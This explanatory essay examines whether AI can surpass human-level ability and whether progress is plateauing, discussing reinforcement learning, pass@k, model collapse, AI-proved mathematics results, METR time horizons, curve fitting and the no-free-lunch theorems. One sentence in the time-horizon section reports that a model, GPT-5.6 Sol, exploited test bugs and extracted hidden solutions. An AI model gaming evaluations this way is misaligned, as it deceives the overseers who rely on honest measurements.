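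AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and won them all. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games that strong human players, many of them amateurs, had played online. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting training.

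Go suits this approach unusually well because a computer can simulate it perfectly, games end quickly, and the rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming share some of these advantages, so developers concentrate on them when they use reinforcement learning on language models, though the gains from any given training recipe level off. But language models start from human text, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives them new abilities.

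### The dispute over pass@k

Much of the disagreement concerns a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here is an invented example in which a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning take a test with two problems.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
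|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@10 | 42% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer. The base model, given enough attempts, solves more problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared base models from several families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher when allowed few attempts per problem, but often scored lower when allowed many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. They concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already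 present in the base models. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already occasionally do, but removes some approaches that sometimes worked.

A high pass@k can come from luck. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most of the cases they checked. But in 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another language model accepted its reasoning. By that measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on two years of AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. This result depends on how reliable the grading model is.

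Another objection is that the training was too short and too narrow. In the same year, researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of problems that the starting model had failed at on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so it may already have had some of these abilities but succeeded too rarely for the test to detect them.

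*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved in models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This result supports Yue and colleagues as much as it counters them, because the new ideas came from the teacher. If the teacher always has to know more than the student, the method can bring students up to the level of the best teacher but not beyond it.

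I give less weight to the word "already" in this dispute than either side does.

Almost every model gives any possible proof some tiny probability, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. In practice, it matters whether an answer turns up once in 100 attempts or once in a billion. What a base model can solve in 256 attempts is also not the same as what humans can solve, so even if reinforcement learning only made rare successes common, those successes could include some that no person had achieved.

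### Training on a model's own output

Since human text is limited, developers increasingly train models on text that models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that this can severely degrade the models, a process known as model collapse. Dubach's *The Impossible Backhand* describes it as a feedback loop in which models first lose the rare parts of their data, then their narrower text ends up on the internet and narrows the data for the next generation.

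To see how this happens, suppose a model estimates the average and spread of people's heights from 100 measurements, then generates 100 artificial heights for the next model to learn from. A sample tends to understate the spread slightly, and with the standard fitting formula the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is only 37% of its original value. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers keep the original data and add the artificial data to it.

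Checking a model's output makes a more fundamental difference because it adds information that the output alone didn't contain. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on games it had played against itself, and it improved because the rules of Go determined who had won each one. Similarly, when a model writes 1,000 proofs and trains on the 50 that a proof checker accepts, the added information is which 50 were right.

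### Problems nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems provide a direct test of the ceiling claim because there is no human solution to imitate, but claims to have solved them need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems as open, had used "open" to mean that he didn't know of a solution.

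Bloom later helped build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selects 68 conjectures from the site that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The model works without human guidance or internet access, and gets one attempt per problem with a budget of $300.

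OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page listed 17 of the problems as solved, with or without AI, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

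That release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly all of them from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can run the model. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not how much help the model had.

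The same distinction applies to the most famous result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly prime numbers are spread. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

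What we know about the AI's contribution comes from Alpöge's own account. He says that he found a way to extend a method from 1969, that Claude supplied crucial steps, and that near the end it "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody has yet produced a version of the proof that people can follow. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that the proof is formally verified and expects understanding it to be arduous.

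OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution has weaker support. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it, and that human researchers had been close to a solution. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reported that people had not verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as the Riemann proof.

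A defender of the ceiling could reply that these systems combine known techniques with enormous effort. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours did about 440 years of full-time work, if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. Adamczewski and Bloom agree that it is hard to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods. But effort on that scale doesn't explain every case. Astra disproved one of the 68 Erdős conjectures in 15 hours of working time, for $218, and succeeded in all six attempts.

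These results refute the claim that systems which begin with human examples can't surpass people at any task. They don't show that imitation alone is enough to surpass people, because the systems also learned by reinforcement and used a great deal of computation while performing the tasks.

### When no cheap check exists

Lean makes mathematics an easy case, but even there checking can be laborious. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Human grading is slower still. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees for each. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system, and reinforcement learning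 can require grades for hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Developers often grade essays, legal advice or business plans with a second model, trained to predict what human judges would prefer. People can often recognise better work than they can produce, so a model trained with this grader may come to write better than the judges. But it can't learn a distinction the judges never make. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, 4% are wrong but convincing, and the judges accept both. Only one in five accepted answers is then right, however many answers the model generates, and training on them reinforces the convincing mistakes along with the correct answers.

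Some work can eventually be checked reliably against real-world results. A clinical trial can show whether a drug helps patients, but it may take years and cost many millions of dollars, so a model can learn from very few trials. A simulation would give faster answers, but the model would also learn any errors in the simulation.

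## Is AI progress levelling off now?

For most of the time that deep learning has been growing, critics have predicted that it would stall. In January 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that it might be approaching a wall. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. Three later claims are specific enough to compare with what happened next.

### Three claims of a stall

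Marcus made the case again in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. He wrote that scaling laws are only observations, which may stop holding, and that deep learning might already be near diminishing returns. He argued that larger models had become more fluent without improving as much in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

At the time, the best models could do programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to the METR estimates that Understanding AI quotes. A year later GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks, and by February 2026 the leading model could do 12-hour ones. The essay was wrong about what models would be able to do. Its complaint about reliability still applies, since models continue to state falsehoods with confidence. Marcus also wanted researchers to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols.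 A model that writes and runs code to check a calculation does something like that, although it is far from the hybrid design he had in mind.

Doubts returned in November 2024, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. *Bloomberg* described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. The reports seem to have been right about the training runs. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at a high price, and stopped offering it to software developers within months.

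But many readers were wrong to take the reports as news about AI in general. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months.

The newest claim comes from the Stanford AI100 panel of 12 experts, which reported on 10 November 2026. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that new high-quality data is running short and computation for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also says AI "is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't yet show up in companies' returns or national statistics.

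It is too early to judge this prediction, but it is narrower than the headline suggests. The panel expects progress to continue but to come from different sources. If the panel is right, the next few years should look like the period after November 2024, with one source of gains weakening and others growing.

### Why every test flattens

Anyone who tracks AI progress through test scores will keep seeing plateaus, because scores on a test with a maximum mark must eventually level off. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty, and that ability rises steadily by one unit a year. Suppose also that there are two tests, one with questions four units harder than the other's.

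| Year | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 88% |

From year 6 to year 10, progress appears to stall on the easier test and surge on the harder one, though both measure the same steady rise. Scores on the harder test will flatten too, a few years later.

Researchers usually respond by writing a new test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on a new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so there is no long trend line to draw. No one could have predicted from a chart of reading-comprehension scores from 2013 that they would rise sharply after 2016.

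One solution is to link the tests through models that have taken both. Someone with only the year 6 scores, 88% and 12%, could use the formula to calculate that the tests are four units apart, and then place every model on a single scale with no maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way. It still needs some test that the best model has not mastered, because if a model gets full marks on everything, we can't tell whether it is slightly or vastly better than its predecessor.

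### The main measures in 2026

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year, so the best public models were still improving at that rate or slightly faster.

That usual rate is faster than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seems to have come from reasoning models.

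ARC-AGI-3 is a bounded test, but it is recent and was very hard for AI when it came out. It gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Only the 62.7% is directly comparable with the scores of other companies' models. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the harness can add without any change to the model.

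METR's time horizons cover a longer period. METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on a set of tasks, most of them in software.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
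| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer 2026 | between 11 and over 270 hours |

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, dropped some flawed ones and found faster recent growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, estimates the new rate at about tenfold a year. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses so much of companies' computing budgets that they can no longer expand that training as quickly.

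We can't tell from the last rows of the table whether that slowdown has begun. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. One lucky success or failure at that length can therefore move the estimate a long way. GPT-5.6 Sol also exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Its horizon is 11.3 hours or over 270 hours depending on how METR counts the cheating, and METR trusts neither figure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the length of the longest tasks limits what anyone can measure. The longer, more open-ended tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 should help.

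### What an S-curve looks like from below

A steady exponential rise can be the early part of an S-curve. The standard version, the logistic curve, has the formula

y = L / (1 + e^−k(t − t₀))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the time of the inflection point and k sets the speed. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve almost coincides with the exponential L × e^k(t − t₀). Dividing one formula by the other gives a simple result. The logistic curve lies below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling that it has already reached.

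| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Time to the inflection point, if y doubles every four months at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | none |

At 10% of its ceiling, the curve is only 10% below an exponential. No one could see a gap that small in METR's data, because the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ranges from 5 to 66 hours. METR called that estimate "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. By the time the shortfall was obvious, the inflection point would be a few months away or already past.

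This also limits what optimists can conclude. If several years of measurements stay within 30% of an exponential, a logistic ceiling must be at least about three times the current level. At recent rates, progress would reach that level in roughly one and a half doublings, or six months. A clean exponential record therefore gives no reason to expect a ceiling soon, but it can't rule one out beyond about six months.

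### A fitted inflection point in June 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* included a logistic fit that put the inflection point far in the future. But in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

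An inflection point on 6 June implies a ceiling of twice the curve's height on that date, because the exponent is zero there and the formula gives y = L/2. OpenAI had released its o3 model seven weeks earlier. METR first measured the model's horizon at about 90 minutes, and later at about 110. If the curve stood at 90 to 110 minutes on 6 June, it would level off between three hours and three hours forty minutes.

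Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset. METR measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, which is above the implied ceiling. This is weak evidence, because it is only one model and METR's range for it was very wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that METR attributed the upper end of over 20 hours to noise in limited data.

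METR measured later models on the revised tasks, so comparing them with the fitted ceiling requires an adjustment. The revision raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes, or about 37%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion, a rough correction based on one model, puts it between four and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that within a few months of the estimate, reaching about 12 hours, and even the low end of its range is about five. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

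The failure occurred because the last few models in the dataset happened to improve in nearly a straight line. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, so the fitting procedure placed the curve's inflection point among those models. Fitting the same kind of curve to newer data would produce a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, which a new model might also exceed.

### Base models times reasoning

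The paper's main argument doesn't rest on that single curve. Ge and his co-authors accept that the data alone can't settle the question, so they propose a mechanism:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is a model's ability without reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of its step-by-step thinking (zero for models that don't do any), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each ability follows its own S-curve over time. As base models level off, improvements in reasoning keep the product rising, so overall progress can look exponential even though each S-curve flattens.

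The fitted inflection point for base models falls on 21 November 2024, the same month as reports of disappointing training runs. For reasoning, it falls on 6 June 2026. The model predicts a plateau after that unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

A theorem in the paper describes the general case, in which k technologies multiply together and reach their inflection points one after another. With three technologies, the logarithm of the total at first rises three times as fast as it would with one. It rises twice as fast after the first inflection point, then at the single-technology rate after the second, and hardly at all after the third. Growth in this idealised version can only slow down. Actual progress sped up around 2024, and the fitted model can reproduce that only because reasoning contributes nothing until it is introduced. A new technology can speed up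 growth again at any later date, and the paper acknowledges that breakthroughs would keep exponential growth going.

They compared five fits by their mean squared error in minutes. The square root of each error gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base times reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
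| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base times reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base times reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The table is a poor test of whether growth is exponential, although it seems to favour the logistic versions. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5. The single logistic curve was fitted to the horizon in minutes, which is also the measure used to rank the fits in the table. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on the last few models, because missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the squared error, while missing a 5-minute horizon by 100% adds only 25.

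The bottom row is little evidence about whether growth is exponential. If γ₂ is close to zero, the reasoning part drops out and the two-part exponential model becomes METR's single exponential, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was more than eight times as large because it was fitted to something else, the AI models' chances of success on individual tasks.

The paper acknowledges most of this. It says that the comparison is not fair, that its models have more adjustable constants than METR's, and that all errors were measured on the data used for fitting. It also says nobody has tested the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and presents its own work as an alternative hypothesis.

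The two-part model can also be checked against later data. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. Continuing that trend from just under three hours in November 2025 gives a time horizon of about six hours by July, or about eight on the revised tasks. But METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring, so both the model and METR's old trend were too low by half before the model's predicted slowdown had begun. This doesn't disprove the model's mechanism, since reasoning may have had more room to improve than the 2025 data suggested.

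### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public models are only part of the evidence, because companies use their newest systems internally for months before releasing them. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They had access to private data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and they conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

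METR estimated from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR's overall judgement, which covers more than the index, was also that progress was about twice as fast, but with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

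The result depends partly on the unreleased models. Anthropic's technical report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer systems. Anthropic says its index rose about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview then scored nearly six points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above it, within the margin of error. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone who saw only public models could describe a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

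Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons why its estimate might be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much models have improved at other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

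Anthropic started slowly, and Naam argues that much of its acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. The Epoch index gives this some support, since the best public models from any company have kept close to their earlier trend. Epoch's trend may also look steadier than Anthropic's because it leaves out the unreleased models. Either way, the benchmarks show steady or accelerating progress.

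METR also looked for obstacles that might end the acceleration, and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computation would hold up progress over the next 12 months. This is hard to reconcile with the Stanford panel's view that data is running short, though the panel was writing about the whole field. METR said it was not confident in its assessment, and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study. In informal polls, employees thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. One person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. CNA also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

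Nobody outside the two organisations can check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

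### Naam's case from real work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that work inside the AI companies looks very different from news like this, which can make it sound as if AI will soon do months of work unsupervised. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while benchmark scores imply horizons of between six and nine hours. These figures give his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps.

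Some of the gap was predictable. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, and a specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also mostly use tasks that a program can grade, which tend to be clearer than real ones. Maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a popular coding test, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

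An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to messy tasks. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. If one real task in six were impossible whatever its length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken, the model would have to succeed at 96% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On METR's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to between three and four minutes, a twentyfold drop. The 50% horizon would only fall from 12 hours to about six.

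Naam knows about this problem. His 16-minute horizon for OpenAI is higher than the company's own figure because he adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions. But with a curve this flat, a slightly different guess about the share of impossible tasks could make the horizon several times longer or shorter. He has strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate the work a company can trust AI to do, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

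Whether AI is plateauing depends more on the growth rate than on the gap. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons have, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lags about 20 months behind the charts. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than that. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts predicted, and that the gap is therefore widening. Here is how long a 16-minute horizon would take to reach an eight-hour working day at different rates.

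| Horizon doubles every | Time to reach eight hours |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 9.8 years |

Four months of data from one company are too little to distinguish between the last two rows with any confidence. The mix of tasks may also have changed. If staff trusted each new model with harder and vaguer requests, success rates could stay flat even as the models became much more useful.

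Anthropic's figures on real work suggest the opposite. The company rates how much of each AI research task it leaves to Claude, and the share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Because a supervisor can catch mistakes and send the work back, a model can lead a long task well before it could complete such tasks alone four times out of five. The two companies may therefore be describing similar systems. Both companies have products to sell, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

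METR has tried a more independent test on a public project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Each further 1% improvement had cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real improvement. Two models released less than a year later, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, which would have cost about $2,500 and $3,750 in human labour. The project's maintainer found many of the ideas unoriginal, though he thought about 70% of them could in principle go into the project.

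## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

Test scores and time horizons can show that AI has not levelled off yet, but they can't rule out a ceiling further up. Some people look for a ceiling in mathematics instead, usually in the no-free-lunch theorems. The popular version of these theorems, that all algorithms perform equally well on average, omits the conditions under which it is true and conflates three different results.

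The learning theorem is about guessing the labels of inputs the learner hasn't seen. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of it in the mid-1990s. The search theorem, which Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about looking for the best of many candidates, such as the shortest delivery route. The worst-case theorem comes from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Its conclusion is about a single bad task, whereas the other two theorems are about averages.

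### The learning theorem

Suppose there is a finite number of possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. The target function gives each input its correct label. A learner is any fixed procedure that takes some inputs with their correct labels and predicts the labels of the rest. A neural network together with its training method is a learner, and so is the procedure of always answering 0.

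Any learner could simply memorise the labels it has seen, so the theorem counts errors only on the other inputs. For every learner, and for every set of training inputs that leaves at least one input out:

average error on unseen inputs, over all possible target functions = 1/2

This uniform average gives every logically possible target function the same weight. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners in pairs and found that, loosely speaking, learner A beats learner B on as many target functions as B beats A. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, called the result a conservation law, in which equally bad performance on some problems offsets any good performance on others.

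A case with four inputs shows why. Two learners have seen that input 1 has label 0 and input 4 has label 1, and must guess the labels of inputs 2 and 3. Four functions fit the labels they have seen. One learner guesses 0 for input 2 and 1 for input 3, and the other guesses the reverse.

| True labels of inputs 2 and 3 | Score of guess (0, 1) | Score of guess (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
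| 0, 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all four | 50% | 50% |
| Average without the row 1, 0 | 67% | 33% |

The last row shows the average scores when the learner can rule out one completion. The inputs might be four oven temperatures in increasing order, with label 1 if a piece of metal melts. Metal that melts at one temperature also melts at every higher one, so the labels can switch only once, from 0 to 1. That excludes the completion 1, 0, which would make the full series 0, 1, 0, 1. The first guess then scores 67% on average and the second 33%.

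The two training examples are the same in both averages, so the advantage comes entirely from knowledge about melting that the examples don't contain. A learner that favours single switches has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data to others that fit equally well. This bias helps the learner predict melting, but the learner would score zero if the true series were 0, 1, 0, 1.

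For any unseen input, the general proof pairs target functions that differ only in the label of that input. Both functions in a pair give the learner the same training examples, so the learner makes the same guess for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other. The learner is therefore right half the time on that input, and the same reasoning applies to every other unseen input.

Across all possible histories, learners have the same distribution of scores as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule, whether it expects the same as yesterday or the opposite, gets all three days right in one history,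 two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and no days right in one.

### Why more examples don't help

The theorem holds however many examples the learner sees. Suppose there are a million inputs and the learner has seen the labels of all but one. The two target functions that fit those labels disagree about the remaining label and have equal weight, so the learner's chance of guessing it correctly is still one half.

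Giving every target function the same weight is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each label, so nobody could learn anything in such a world. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts his law but argues that this way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise think the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

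The theorem also depends on how one measures errors. It holds when each guess is either right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) had already noted that under other measures, such as squared error, some learners are better than others even on the uniform average. If the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a learner that answers 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while a learner that answers 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25.

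The loss that language models minimise is another exception. A model that gives probability 0.9 to one of two equally likely labels has an average loss of about 1.20, while a model that gives each label one half has a loss of about 0.69. Cautious learners therefore do better than confident ones on the uniform average. But the best possible learner would give each label one half whatever examples it had seen, so even with this loss no learner gains anything from data.

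### The search theorem

In a search problem, each candidate has a value that the searcher can discover only by examining that candidate. For example, a company looking for a cheap delivery route can calculate the cost of one route at a time. A search method is a rule for choosing which candidate to examine next, given the values found so far. The theorem covers methods that never examine the same candidate twice.

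For any two such methods a and b, any number of looks m, and any sequence d of m values:

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

- f is a function that gives each candidate its value. The sum runs over every possible function from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of values.
- P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a, in its first m looks, finds exactly the values in d, in that order, when f is the true function.

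If a method has no random element, this probability is always 0 or 1, so each side of the equation is the number of functions on which the method finds the sequence d. The theorem states that this number is the same for every method.

With three candidates and two possible values, 0 and 1, there are eight functions. A given method always examines the same candidate first, and the value it finds determines which one it examines next. Someone who knows the method and the sequence of values it found can work out which candidate had which value, so the eight functions produce eight different sequences. Only eight sequences of three 0s and 1s exist, so every method produces each of them exactly once. Any score that depends only on the sequence therefore has the same average for every method.

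One odd consequence of the theorems is that, in a search for the lowest point of a landscape, a method that always heads uphill does as well, on the uniform average, as one that always heads downhill (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the equality does not hold for methods that revisit candidates, as many practical methods do. Revisiting wastes effort, so a method that remembers which candidates it has tried has an advantage even on the uniform average. The equality also fails for some problems of self-play, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero. Wolpert and Macready proved in 2005 that when the goal is to produce a champion by having players compete, some methods are better than others across all possible games of the kind they studied.

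### When the search theorem holds

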